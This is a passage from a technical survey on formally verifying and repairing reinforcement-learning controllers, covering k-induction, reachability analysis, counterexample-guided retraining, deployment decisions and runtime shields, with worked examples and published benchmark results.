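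Raising k doesn't always work. Suppose the disturbance can only be −0.5, 0 or 0.5, and the machine vibrates dangerously when x is between 1.2 and 1.4. Runs start at 0, so x is always a multiple of 0.5 and never enters that band. But the step query allows a sequence that starts at 0.8, stays there for any number of steps with no disturbance, and then jumps to 1.3.

The auditor can fix this by proving a stronger property. "x is a multiple of 0.5" is an *invariant*, meaning that it holds at the start and every transition preserves it. It also rules out the dangerous band. If the auditor adds it to the original property, the solver can no longer start at 0.8, and k = 1 is enough. The stronger property is easier to prove because the auditor can also assume more in the step case.

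Another remedy is to require the k good states to be all different. This is safe because the shortest run to a bad state never visits the same state twice. In the example, the longest possible sequence is −0.7, −0.2, 0.3, 0.8 (or the same sequence shifted slightly), so the step query becomes UNSAT at k = 5. The remedy doesn't help if a run can pass through new states forever, which is possible in a system with infinitely many states.

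Finding a suitable stronger statement is often the hard part. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes attempts to prove that a spacecraft reaches its docking target, using simpler properties such as a decreasing distance to the target. The counterexamples clustered where the spacecraft was already close to the target along one axis, because it has to make complicated manoeuvres there. Some of these counterexamples may be real behaviour, since a spacecraft can back away briefly and still dock. If so, the simpler property is false, and excluding unreachable states would not make the proof succeed.

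In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) proved by k-induction that a spacecraft docks, but they first made the problem easier. They cut the network's two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, replaced tanh with ReLU, and started the spacecraft within 5 metres of the target instead of 150. They also rewarded reductions in the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, because the induction used that sum to measure progress.

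An invariant can also come from a separate proof about the physics, as in the aircraft study by Teuber and colleagues. Their earlier proof shows that certain actions always keep the system inside a set of safe states. If the solver shows that the network chooses only those actions in those states, then by induction the system, once inside the set, stays there at every later step.

A SAT verdict on such a query is harder to interpret. For a highway-driving network with two layers of 16 neurons, *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* reports a 1.9-hour check that returned 11,059 regions of counterexamples. In each region the network leaves the permitted actions, but the car does not necessarily crash. The researchers also saw a crash in simulation where their proof implied that braking would be safe, but it disappeared when they reran the simulation with a finer time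 step.

### Alternating between search and proof

An auditor doesn't know in advance whether a property holds, so whiRL 2.0 tries to refute it and prove it in turn:

1. Run the bounded search with the current k. If the verdict is SAT, the property is false.
2. Run the induction query. If the verdict is UNSAT, the property holds for runs of any length.
3. If neither query settles the matter, raise k by one and repeat until time runs out.

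Aurora, the congestion controller, is a special case because its runs may start in any state. The step query therefore can't start outside the initial states, although many of those states may never occur on a real link. (The audit above describes why the tool's two liveness proofs for Aurora are in dispute.)

whiRL 2.0 also searches for invariants by repeated halving, much as Yang and colleagues' tool later searched for breakpoints. One of its searches concerns a clear network, where Aurora should not lower its sending rate but sometimes does. The tool fixes the range of the inputs and asks whether the output can be as low as some value b. If so, it tries a lower value, and if not, a higher one. After a few seconds, it has a limit on how sharply Aurora can cut its rate on a clear network.

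A second search covers heavy packet loss with low latency. The user chooses an upper limit P for the ratio of packets sent to packets received, and the tool looks for a value L for which Aurora always cuts its rate when all ten ratios in its history lie between L and P. The search stops when it has narrowed L to an interval no more than 1 wide.

Amir and colleagues call these results invariants, but each is a fact about a single decision. It holds at every step where the inputs are in the stated range, and it doesn't show that a run stays in that range. An auditor would still have to combine it with the transition relation to prove a property of whole runs.

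Each result also applies only to the network that was checked. Aurora networks with similar rewards can fail under different patterns of packet loss, so a limit proved for one may be false for another, and each retrained version needs its own proof.

### What whiRL 2.0 proved about Pensieve and DeepRM

The original audit checked Pensieve in poor network conditions for videos of up to nine chunks. The later proof by Amir and colleagues uses k-induction and allows any number of remaining chunks, so its result does not depend on the length of the video.

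The formula in the paper's appendix is narrower than the requirement stated in words. It assumes that the last eight chunks all took the same time to download, that this time was a multiple of 0.1 seconds from 4 to 15 seconds, and that the last chunk arrived at the second-lowest resolution. As printed, the proof shows only that some other resolution then scores higher than the highest one, so Pensieve won't choose the highest. It doesn't rule out the second-highest resolution, and it doesn't cover download times that vary from chunk to chunk, which are common on a poor connection.

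For DeepRM, the job scheduler, the tool needed no induction. Amir and colleagues let every input that describes the cluster's load take any value between 0 and 1, then checked whether the network could ever rank waiting above starting the second job. The solver returned UNSAT in a few seconds. Because this range over-approximates the real loads, the result holds for them too. The proof covers queues of five identical jobs, whether small or large. It holds in every state with such a queue, so it holds at every step of every run.

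The original audit found two states in which DeepRM failed to wait although the cluster was full. The proof shows that with a full cluster and five identical jobs, DeepRM never gives waiting the highest score, so these states were not rare exceptions. Proofs can therefore confirm faults as well as rule them out.

### Requirements without a time limit

k-induction and invariants can't settle every case. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a policy with memory satisfies a requirement that has no time limit. Their proof uses the fact that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. They take an environment whose next state is simply the network's last action, and ask whether the first number in the action ever exceeds a constant, which again comes down to the halting problem.

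They also point out a mistake in the corresponding proof for policies without memory, in a 2022 version of the work by Akintunde and colleagues. That proof builds a step function out of ReLUs, which is impossible because a step function jumps between values and a finite combination of continuous functions like ReLU can't. The conclusion probably still holds, because if the environment returns the network's whole output as its next input, a network without memory behaves like a recurrent one, and the newer proof applies.

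Both arguments need numbers with unlimited precision. A deployed controller stores a fixed number of digits and so has finitely many states, but usually far too many to enumerate. In practice, what matters is which requirements the available methods can settle. Hosseini and colleagues compare three, and for the two commonest kinds of requirement they can give these answers:

| Method | "Always safe" | "Eventually good" |
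|---|---|---|
| Search up to k steps | can refute | can prove, if every run reaches a good state within k steps |
| Loop search | can do neither | can refute |
| Invariant | can prove | can refute, by showing that no run ever reaches a good state |

Any of the three may also return "unknown". The algorithm searches for an invariant from two directions at once. One part starts from the initial states and computes every state the system can reach after one step, then two, and so on, until a step adds nothing new. For the small controller, the ranges are 0, then −0.5 to 0.5, then −1 to 1, then −1.5 to 1.5. The next range is also −1.5 to 1.5, so that range is an invariant, which proves x < 1.6. If the limit were 1.4, the search would have found the violation at the third step.

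The other part starts from all states, including unreachable ones, and computes where the system can be after one step, two steps, and so on. If every state the system can be in after some number of steps is safe, and the steps up to that point were safe from the real starting states, the property holds forever. For the small controller, one step brings every state into the range from −1.5 to 1.5.

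Sometimes only one of the two parts succeeds. Consider a robot that starts one metre from its charging dock, halves the distance at each step, and must never be more than a metre away. The first part never finishes, because every step from the initial state adds a new distance. If the model allows distances of up to ten metres, the largest possible distance in the second part falls to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.625 metres, which is within the limit, so the proof succeeds after four steps.

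Hosseini and colleagues used this algorithm for their cart-pole checks, with the cart starting in the centre and the pole upright. The policy with two recurrent layers passed at all four angle limits. Each proof took at most 12 seconds and covers runs of any length in their approximated model. Each failure of the policy with a single layer of 16 neurons took less than three seconds to find.

For a third policy, with one layer of 32 neurons, the algorithm found an invariant for the strictest tilt limit, 4.5 degrees, in 41 seconds, but timed out after 10,000 seconds at 6 and 18 degrees. This is strange because a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6 and 18, so the first proof should cover the other two limits. The ranges computed from the initial state don't depend on the limit, so the algorithm should have found the same invariant each time. Someone should rerun these cases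 before relying on the 4.5-degree proof.

"Eventually" requirements took longer to check. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether a pendulum always swings upright, using four definitions of "upright" and searching up to 20 steps. Bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. For the policy with two recurrent layers of ten neurons, the program timed out on three of the four definitions.

Other methods for recurrent networks face a similar trade-off. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) notes that invariant-inference methods scale better than unrolling but may be inconclusive because their approximation errors accumulate.

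### Reachable sets

*Reachability analysis* computes a set that contains every state the system could be in at a given time. As *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains, it can run forwards from the initial states or backwards from the unsafe ones. If the forward sets contain no unsafe states up to some time limit, the result means much the same as an UNSAT verdict with that bound. If they do contain unsafe states, the result is "unknown". Tools that model continuous time also cover the moments between the controller's decisions, which an unrolled formula leaves out.

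The current state of these tools is visible in an annual competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 problems, with time windows from under a second to 40 seconds. The networks had at most a thousand neurons. Three of the problems show how much an "unknown" depends on the tool:

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
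| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | verified in 67 s | verified in 825 s |
| Quadrotor | verified in 33 s | verified in 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result reported | unknown |

CROWN-Reach had to divide the quadrotor's initial states into 1,024 pieces to get its proof. In Akinwande and colleagues' comparison, CORA was inconclusive on a quadrotor problem from the 2025 competition. CORA's developers tuned its settings for each problem in the 2026 competition.

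On the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA could not rule out a violation because its reachable set grew too fast. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear safety requirement, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. Calculating either quantity involves squares and a square root. Mandal and colleagues also tried several reachable-set methods on docking and could not get a guarantee from any of them. They succeeded with induction, but they proved that the spacecraft arrives, whereas the competition problem was to show that it stays within the speed limit, so the results are not directly comparable.

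Even verdicts of "falsified" and "verified" can conflict if two tools model the controller differently. On the single pendulum, three of the tools verified the requirement and the fourth, immrax, falsified it. In this problem the controller chooses a new action every 0.05 seconds, but immrax models it as reacting continuously.

When a tool returns "unknown", the auditor can often still prove a narrower claim. JuliaReach could not verify the docking requirement for initial velocities of up to 0.28 metres per second in each direction, but it succeeded in seven seconds when the limit was 0.14. The auditor can report that proof if the report also states the range it covers, and can then search the remaining velocities for a violating trace.

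## Retraining or repairing the policy from its violating traces

Once an auditor has confirmed some violating traces and sorted them into failure modes, someone has to change the policy. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Train the policy.
2. Search for violations of every property.
3. Use the traces to change the policy, through further training or a direct edit.
4. Search again, and stop when every property passes or time runs out.

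Researchers call such loops *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier as unintuitive but surprisingly successful on many problems. However, much of that success has been with networks that learn proofs of stability or safety, not with policies.

### Repairing the small controller

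The first trace found for the small controller was 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, in which the policy does nothing at x = 1. Suppose an engineer subtracts 0.2 from the action whenever x ≥ 0.98 and changes nothing else. The action at x = 1 is then −0.2, so the next disturbance can take x no higher than 1.3, and this trace can no longer occur. But disturbances of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.5 still give 0, 0.5, 0.95, 1.45, because the patch doesn't apply at x = 0.95.

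The engineer could keep patching. If each patch extends the corrected range down by 0.02, five patches cover everything from 0.9 to 1, and the controller is safe. Patches 0.001 wide would take 100 rounds, and patches that change the action only at the recorded state would never cover the whole range.

It is better to repair the failure mode itself, the late correction. Let the policy act once |x| exceeds b:

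π_b(x) = −ReLU(x − b) + ReLU(−x − b).

As before, the controller is safe exactly when b < 0.9. With b = 0.8, x never exceeds 1.3, and induction with k = 1 proves this for runs of any length. The five patches leave less margin, since x can jump from just below 0.9 to just below 1.4.

Every repair needs a fresh search. Replaying the old traces is a quick first test, but the patch at 0.98 passes it and is still unsafe. The fresh search should also use a larger k if possible, because retraining can merely postpone a failure. For example, if the machine's motor can move x by at most 0.4 per step, disturbances of 0.5 raise x by at least 0.1 per step whatever the policy does, so x can reach 1.4 within 14 steps. A policy that always pushes down as hard as it can has no violating trace of 13 steps or fewer, so a ten-step search would accept it, even though no policy can make a machine with this motor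 safe.

### Training on the traces

The simplest use of a trace is to start some training runs from its states. This requires a simulator that can start in any state and a reward that penalizes the failure. For the small controller with uniformly random disturbances, about one three-step run in 6,000 fails from x = 0. From x = 1, one step in ten fails, so the learner sees the failure often enough to learn from it. If the trace is spurious, though, the learner trains on situations that never arise. Too many unusual starts can also make the policy worse in ordinary situations.

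A second option is to add *corrected state-action pairs*, which give the action the network should have taken in each state. This requires knowing the right action. For the small controller at x = 1, any action below −0.1 prevents a violation at the next step. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gets its corrections from a separate safety controller that takes over when it predicts a safety violation. It uses that controller's data to adjust the policy while changing the policy's behaviour as little as possible.

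The correction may come too late in the trace. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe a car already going too fast to stop before an obstacle. Correcting its last action is useless because the mistake happened several steps earlier.

Retraining a policy on its failures can change its actions in many other states, because all of a network's actions depend on the same weights. Kresse and colleagues retrained cruise-control policies on their failures, mixed with safe examples from the original policy, until the policies passed verification. In one comparison, this retraining changed about 97% of the controllers' actions, while a local repair of the same controllers changed about 8%.

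Yang and colleagues also object that many loops learn from a single counterexample per round, and that each counterexample takes a slow verification run to find. One trace is very little data for a network that learns from thousands of steps.

One approach is to find most counterexamples with a faster method. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses a 60-step gradient search in each training round and adds the counterexamples it finds to the training data. A slower solver then checks the result. In the paper's test on the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the solver returned a proof.

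Another approach is to train on the verifier's bounds directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* explains that these bounds are differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to improve them, with counterexamples as an extra safeguard. In the small controller, the upper bound on the next state is b + 0.5. Its slope with respect to b is 1, so training can lower the bound by reducing b, without using any trace.

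Counterexamples don't replace ordinary training, however many there are. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) first trains a controller on a growing region of states from which it can reach its target, before using any counterexamples. Without the first stage, the method produced no verifiable controller for either cart-pole or a two-dimensional quadrotor.

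### Dividing the state space more finely

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the edges of the current box instead of the exact state, so the policy takes the same action everywhere in a box. A model checker can then search the finite system of boxes. When a property fails, *Trainify* splits the boxes where it failed and resumes training.

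Suppose one box covers x from 0.5 to 1 and the policy does nothing there. The next disturbance can take x to 1.5, so the check fails and Trainify splits the box at 0.75. The policy can now do nothing in the lower half and return −0.2 in the upper half, so x is at most 1.3 after the disturbance. The split makes this policy possible, but training still has to find it. Yang and colleagues criticise Trainify for having no mechanism that discourages the wrong action.

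Trainify splits only the dimensions that appear in the property, since splitting every dimension would turn one box into 2^n boxes, where n is the number of state variables. It doesn't check whether a counterexample is spurious, because the exact starting state that led to the counterexample can't be recovered from a box. Spurious counterexamples cause extra rounds of training, but the finer boxes also give the policy more freedom.

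Trainify produced a verified policy for all 16 combinations of network and property that Jin and colleagues tested across six control tasks. With conventional training, an existing tool verified only eight. It didn't support six of the others and returned "unknown" for two, so its failure to verify them doesn't show that the policies violated their properties. Simulation did find violations in three of these eight unverified policies.

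Average rewards were higher than with conventional training in four of ten cases, equal in four and lower in two. Checking time hardly depended on the size of the network. For one mountain-car property, it rose from 27 to 29 seconds when the layers grew from 16 neurons to 200, while the existing tool's time rose from 46 seconds to over an hour. The main obstacle is the number of boxes, so the method suits systems with few state variables. It also assumes that both the policy and the environment are deterministic.

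### Penalties in the reward

Penalizing violations does not require a corrected action, but the violations have to occur during training. In the earlier example, with one crash per 100,000 runs, raising the penalty from 1,000 to 100,000 points would bring the average penalty to one point per run, but most training batches would still contain no crash.

Reintrainer, the training program by Yang and colleagues, alternates between training with a penalty, verifying the policy, and recalculating the penalty. If the policy rarely breaks a property in training but fails verification, the program adds some generated counterexamples to the stored experience.

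More serious violations receive larger penalties. For example, the mountain-car rule against accelerating left covers positions from −0.60 to −0.40. A violation at −0.50 receives a larger penalty than one at −0.41, where the car has almost left the range. Reintrainer gives more weight to inputs that strongly affect the network's output, and scales the penalty by how far the policy's breakpoint is from the required threshold. For properties that span several steps, it also applies part of the penalty to earlier actions.

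The results below show the average reward over 100 episodes and whether the property held. B1 and B2 are small nonlinear systems that must reach a target, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm.

| Task | Reintrainer | Trainify | Conventional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | −101.9, proved | −103.8, violated | −103.8, violated |
| Cart-pole | 500, proved | 500, violated | 500, violated |
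| Pendulum | −132.9, proved | −328.9, proved | −142.9, proved |
| B1 | −119.1, proved | −122.0, proved | −122.0, proved |
| B2 | −20.8, proved | −23.7, proved | −20.9, proved |
| Tora, smaller network | −50, proved | −50, violated | −50, violated |
| Tora, larger network | −50, proved | −50, violated | −50, violated |

Reintrainer satisfied every property, and its rewards were at least as high as those of conventional training. It tied with conventional training on Cart-pole and Tora, and of its gains elsewhere, only the one on B1 is clearly larger than chance variation between episodes would explain. Yang and colleagues' claim that it significantly outperformed the alternatives in all cases is therefore too strong.

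The Trainify column also needs care, because Trainify's own paper reports a pendulum reward of −131 with a different network, far better than the −329 in that column. It also reports that both Trainify and conventional training passed a similar Tora requirement over a limited number of steps. Most of the properties in the two papers differ, so the "violated" entries don't contradict Trainify's proofs. The Tora formula in the Reintrainer paper mistakenly allows two state variables only the value 1.50. The intended range was probably −1.50 to 1.50, but someone should check the code before relying on those two rows.

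Reintrainer took between about 1 and 16 times as long as conventional training, though never more than 15 minutes. A pendulum experiment with 20 training runs per setting shows why the size of the penalty matters. The average reward was −146.5 with conventional training, −153.7 with a fixed penalty of 2 points per violation, and −144.8 with the full method. The fixed penalty clearly lowered the reward, while the full method's small advantage over conventional training could be due to chance.

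Yang and colleagues also argue that their penalty can't change which policy is best. They rely on a known theorem about rewards of the form

F(s, s′) = γψ(s′) − ψ(s),

where ψ is any function of the state. When a learner adds up these terms over a run, with later ones discounted, everything cancels except a quantity fixed by the starting state, so no policy gains an advantage. But Reintrainer charges its penalty only when the policy takes a forbidden action, so the penalty depends on the action as well as the state, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. If it did, a policy that was best under the old reward would still be best under the new one, even if it broke the property.

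### Practising inside a counterexample

Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, turn each counterexample into a small simulation to get more data from it. As the learner explores, their program groups visited states into safe and unsafe boxes and estimates the probabilities of moving between them. If failures become too frequent, a solver looks for the smallest part of this model in which the probability of failure exceeds the allowed limit. The learner then practises in that part on recorded transitions and receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state.

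The program gets several different counterexamples by forbidding some of the state-action choices in the earlier ones. Each practice phase used between 6 and 21 counterexamples on average, depending on the task, and the solver needed about 0.1 to 4 seconds per counterexample on a laptop. The objection about slow checks therefore largely doesn't apply, at least for models with 30 to 149 boxes.

The next table compares the method with standard reinforcement learning, averaged over ten runs. "Safe" is the share of training episodes without a failure.

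| Task | Safe, standard | Safe, guided | Reward, standard | Reward, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 30% | 57% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Frozen Lake | 34% | 44% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Continuous grid | 55% | 69% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mars rover | 68% | 78% | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Ji and Filieri report an average improvement in safety of 40.3%. Much of it comes from the first grid, where the safe share almost doubled. The other three improved by 14% to 31%. These figures measure safety during training, so they don't prove anything about the final policy, which would need its own check.

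### Editing the policy directly

An engineer can also change the weights without further training. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) does this for a powered ankle prosthesis. Its method searches for new weights in one layer that keep the network's output within set limits, such as how fast the control signal may change, and keep the training error low.

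Whether a repair works depends on which layer it changes. In the small controller, both neurons output 0 at x = 1, so changing the weights that multiply their outputs has no effect there. Adding −0.2 to the network's output works and keeps x at or below 1.3, but it also lets x fall to −1.7. If x must also stay above −1.6, this edit violates a limit that the original controller satisfied, since the original never let x fall below −1.5. Changing b to 0.8 instead satisfies both limits.

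A limit on the output also has to apply at the right step of the trace. ReachECO, the repair program by Kresse and colleagues, finds that step by searching backwards. It handles policies that, like Trainify's, take one action per box. When a reachable set touches a bad state, the program tries other actions at the previous step. If none is safe, it moves back another step and looks for actions that stay safe for one step longer. A solver then chooses one action per box that satisfies all the repairs found so far, preferring actions close to the original ones.

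In the cruise-control task, a car must not hit another car travelling ahead at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five policies and proved them safe for runs of any length, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. This took about 19 seconds when the researchers specified only what counts as a crash and full braking as the correction to try. Retraining the networks instead, for 200,000 steps with a reward based on the safety requirement, produced no policy that was safe in every simulated run.

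Several reachability tools have failed on spacecraft docking, but ReachECO certified three docking policies, following each for more than 850 steps until the spacecraft docked. These policies take one action per box by design, which makes them much easier to verify than ordinary networks. One needed no changes. Another needed changes in five boxes, although it had been safe in every simulated run. The third failed in about a quarter of simulated runs from the region under test, and ReachECO repaired it by changing 3,309 boxes, less than 0.001% of the total. The repairs did not lower rewards.

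A car steering around two obstacles never failed in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification flagged a possible failure at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 boxes in 42 seconds, and the policy then passed verification. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that some of these changes may address rare failures that sampling missed, while others may only compensate for an over-approximate model.

### Keeping what already works

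Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, measured how often a repair damages something else. They divided the starting states of an underwater vehicle and of mountain car into small regions and verified the controller on each region. Their repair method makes random changes to the controller's weights and keeps those that help. A protected version also rejects any change that causes a failure from any of the 100 starts sampled in each region that already works.

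| | Underwater vehicle, unprotected | Underwater vehicle, protected | Mountain car, unprotected | Mountain car, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified regions lost | 9 of 141 | 0 of 141 | 29 of 366 | 0 of 366 |
| Failing regions repaired | 730 of 896 | 730 of 896 | 189 of 523 | 123 of 523 |
| Verified regions afterwards | 132 | 173 | 485 | 469 |

Protection had no visible disadvantage for the underwater vehicle. On mountain car, it prevented all 29 losses but repaired fewer failing regions, and ended with fewer verified regions overall. An operator who already uses the policy in the 366 verified regions would probably still prefer protection.

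Lu and colleagues count a region as "repaired" if 100 sampled starts show no failure, so rare failures may remain. For the underwater vehicle, 730 regions counted as repaired, but when they ran the verifier again at the end, the number of regions with a proof had risen by only 32.

### Whether the loop ends

Retraining is not guaranteed to succeed in general, and for some systems, such as the machine with the weak motor, no safe policy exists. Practical loops therefore have a time limit. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) retrains from the previous round's values until verification succeeds or time runs out, and counts a timeout as a failure. A timeout doesn't show that the task is impossible, since a different network or a tighter model might still work.

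Direct repair can give a stronger guarantee. Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always stops, provided that the boxes, the candidate actions and the number of steps are finite and the solver finds a joint repair whenever one exists. It returns either a verified policy or "unknown". If it tries every action, it finds a repair whenever one exists within its over-approximate model. Trying every action is rarely practical, and the solver may time out, so "unknown" can also mean that the search was incomplete.

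### What a failure suggests about training

Removing a failure may leave its cause in place, so the engineer should check how often the policy met the failing states during training. If it rarely did, the training distribution is probably the cause. Suppose someone trained the small controller with disturbances of at most 0.3. Then x would never pass 1.3, and training would give the policy no reason to act before x = 1. Training with disturbances of up to 0.5 would address the cause and might prevent other, undiscovered failures.

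If the policy often encountered those states and still chose the wrong action, the reward is a more likely cause. A reward that penalizes every correction but not passing 1.4 makes doing nothing the best choice. Adding starting states would then only reinforce the failure. Eliyahu and colleagues suspected a similar reward problem in Pensieve, the video-streaming controller.

The repaired cruise-control policies earned more on average than the originals under the same reward, so the originals had not maximised it. Longer training or better exploration might also have removed some of their failures. In the Mars rover task, by contrast, guidance made exploration safer but lowered the reward. This could be because riskier routes earn more reward, but Ji and Filieri suggest that cautious exploration may simply take longer to find the best policy. Longer training would help distinguish these explanations,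 because a gap caused only by slow exploration should shrink.

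## Deciding whether to deploy the policy

An audit produces confirmed traces, proofs and unsettled queries. After reviewing them, the people responsible for deployment can accept the policy, restrict where it runs, add a component that overrides it, choose another policy, or reject every candidate. They can also retrain the policy, but the retrained version needs a new audit.

Any of these could be right for the small controller. If the machine tolerates anything below 1.6, the engineer can accept the policy, because induction proves that x never gets that high. If the limit is 1.4, the controller is safe wherever disturbances stay below the breakpoint of 0.4, provided someone measures them and stops the machine when they get larger. The engineer could also add a rule that subtracts 0.2 from the action whenever x is 0.9 or more, or switch to the version that starts correcting at 0.8. But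 if the machine has the weak motor, the engineer should reject every policy, because none can make it safe.

### Acceptance tests during training

Eliyahu and colleagues propose using a list of properties as an acceptance test. The engineer runs whiRL at intervals during training to find out when the network passes. They tried this with the properties from their audit on Aurora, the congestion controller, over seven training episodes, and on Pensieve, the video streamer, over ten.

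The verdicts on Aurora didn't change during training. Eventual change and eventual decrease passed after the first episode, and the other two requirements failed at every check. Pensieve satisfied one of its two requirements at the end of training, and it had also learned that one very early. The paper doesn't report whether the other requirement ever held during training.

Training Aurora for six more episodes after the first did not fix any of its problems. An engineer who sees this pattern should probably change the reward or add an override instead of training for longer. However, seven checks of a single controller are weak evidence for a general rule.

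A pass after one training episode is also somewhat suspect. The network has learned little by then, so almost any network may satisfy the property, or the formula may be wrong, as it apparently was for eventual decrease. Running the test on an untrained network is an easy way to check whether passing depends on training.

### Choosing among policies with similar scores

Policies that score equally well can fail in different ways, so an engineer has reason to train many and audit them all. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* does this with 780 policies for a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without a map. Each policy reads seven distance sensors and the direction and distance of the target, then moves forward or turns 30 degrees left or right. The researchers used three training algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO), with 52 random seeds for each and five networks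 per seed, saved at different points in training. Every policy they kept had a success rate of at least 96% in training.

They checked six properties. Three concern a single decision and require that the robot not drive into an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right when it could turn away. The other three rule out endless turning on the spot, either alternately left and right or in full circles in one direction. A full circle takes 12 turns of 30 degrees, so the full-circle queries contain 12 copies of the network. The sensors are also 30 degrees apart, so each turn shifts the readings by one sensor and leaves only one new reading for the solver to choose.

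| | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that can hit an avoidable obstacle | 260 of 260 | 256 of 260 | 236 of 260 |
| Policies that can alternate left and right forever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Violations among full-circle queries that finished | 45% | 31% | 12% |
| Cases where further training lost a full-circle property | 21 | 10 | 1 |

Only two of the 780 policies, both trained with PPO, passed without a violation. The last row of the table is one more reason to deploy the exact version that passed.

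About 9.6% of the 4,680 queries reached the 12-hour limit, and all of those were full-circle queries. Over half of the full-circle queries for DDQN did not finish, so its true share of violations could be from about 22% to 73%.

Gradient attacks, which adjust the input step by step towards a failure, take far less computation than the solver, but they found 1,421 collision violations compared with the solver's 2,126. Gradient attacks alone would have missed a third of the violations, and some unsafe policies might have shown none.

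To detect excessive caution, the researchers searched for the shortest distance to an obstacle at which each policy would still move forward. This distance was twice as long for one of the two surviving policies as for the other, so the less cautious policy is probably the better choice.

Choosing the best of 780 policies by test score would favour those that got lucky in the tests. A proof doesn't depend on luck, so selecting the policies that passed verification doesn't weaken their proofs. But verification rejects 99.7% of the candidates and can't rank the ones it rejects.

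### How often the failure happens

If every candidate policy violates some property, the choice depends on how much harm each failure does and how often it happens, which a violating trace can't show.

When the states are finite and the probabilities known, a *probabilistic model checker* can calculate the rate, as in the sepsis study. Let P_k(x) be the probability of reaching a bad state from x within k steps. It is 1 if x is bad, and 0 if x is not bad and k = 0. Otherwise, it is

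P_k(x) = Σ p(x, x′) · P_{k−1}(x′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′ and p(x, x′) is the probability of moving to x′. Suppose the disturbance to the small controller is −0.5, 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. From x = 1, the chance of failing at the next step is 1/3. From 0.5 with two steps left it is 1/9, and from 0 with three steps left it is the 1/27 given earlier. Allowing a fourth step doubles that to 2/27, so a rate means little without a length of time.

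For states made of real numbers, an auditor can use the upper bounds on P_k from *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The rate also depends on which version of the policy the auditor checks. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) compares policies that choose actions at random with deterministic versions that always take the most probable action. In a simplified Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, both versions reached the other side with a probability of 0.7. In a simplified Crazy Climber, where a climber dodges falling objects, the probability of a collision was 0 for the deterministic version and 1 for the random one. The 1 doesn't show that collisions are frequent, because the query had no time limit and even a tiny risk per step can add up to certainty over an endless game. Still, an auditor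 who checked only the deterministic version would miss the random version's collision risk.

When nobody can list the states, the auditor has to sample, and a violating trace can make sampling much more efficient. With uniform disturbances, the small controller fails in about one three-step run in 6,000, so observing 100 failures would take about 600,000 runs. But every such failure passes through x_2 ≥ 0.9, and the auditor can estimate the two parts separately:

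1. Run the system for two steps many times. About one run in 200 reaches 0.9 or above.
2. Continue from the states that those runs reached. About one continuation in 30 ends at 1.4 or above.

Multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/6,000. Observing 100 successes at each stage takes about 20,000 short runs and 3,000 continuations. The continuations have to start from states the runs reached. If the auditor spread the starts evenly between 0.9 and 1 instead, one in 20 continuations would fail, and the estimate would be 50% too high. The method also measures only the failure mode the auditor already knows about.

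Whether a failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the policy will run and how much harm each failure would cause. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs happens about ten times a day in a fleet that makes a million runs a day. That may be acceptable if the failure blurs a video, but not if it causes a crash.

Sometimes the decision to deploy should depend on the worst case, regardless of the estimated failure rate. This applies when an opponent can choose the disturbances, because the opponent can make a rare failure happen on every run. It also applies when the failure rate depends on conditions that nobody has measured or that may change, such as weather or network traffic. When a single failure would be catastrophic, even a small error in the estimate matters too much to rely on it.

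### Overriding the policy at run time

An engineer who can't accept a failure but wants to keep the policy can add a *shield*, which checks each action before the system carries it out. After their analysis of Atari agents, Giacobbe and colleagues built a *bounded-prescience shield*, which looks H steps ahead in the game's emulator:

1. Follow the agent's own choices for H steps. If no bad state appears, take the agent's action.
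2. Otherwise, go back and try other sequences of actions.
3. Take the action the agent likes best among those that begin at least one safe sequence of H steps.
4. If there is no such action, take the agent's original choice.

Like the audit, the shield runs a bounded search, but it searches for a sequence of actions that avoids failure rather than for a way the policy can fail. One safe sequence is enough here because the games are deterministic during play. In a system with disturbances, the actions would have to be safe against every disturbance the model allows.

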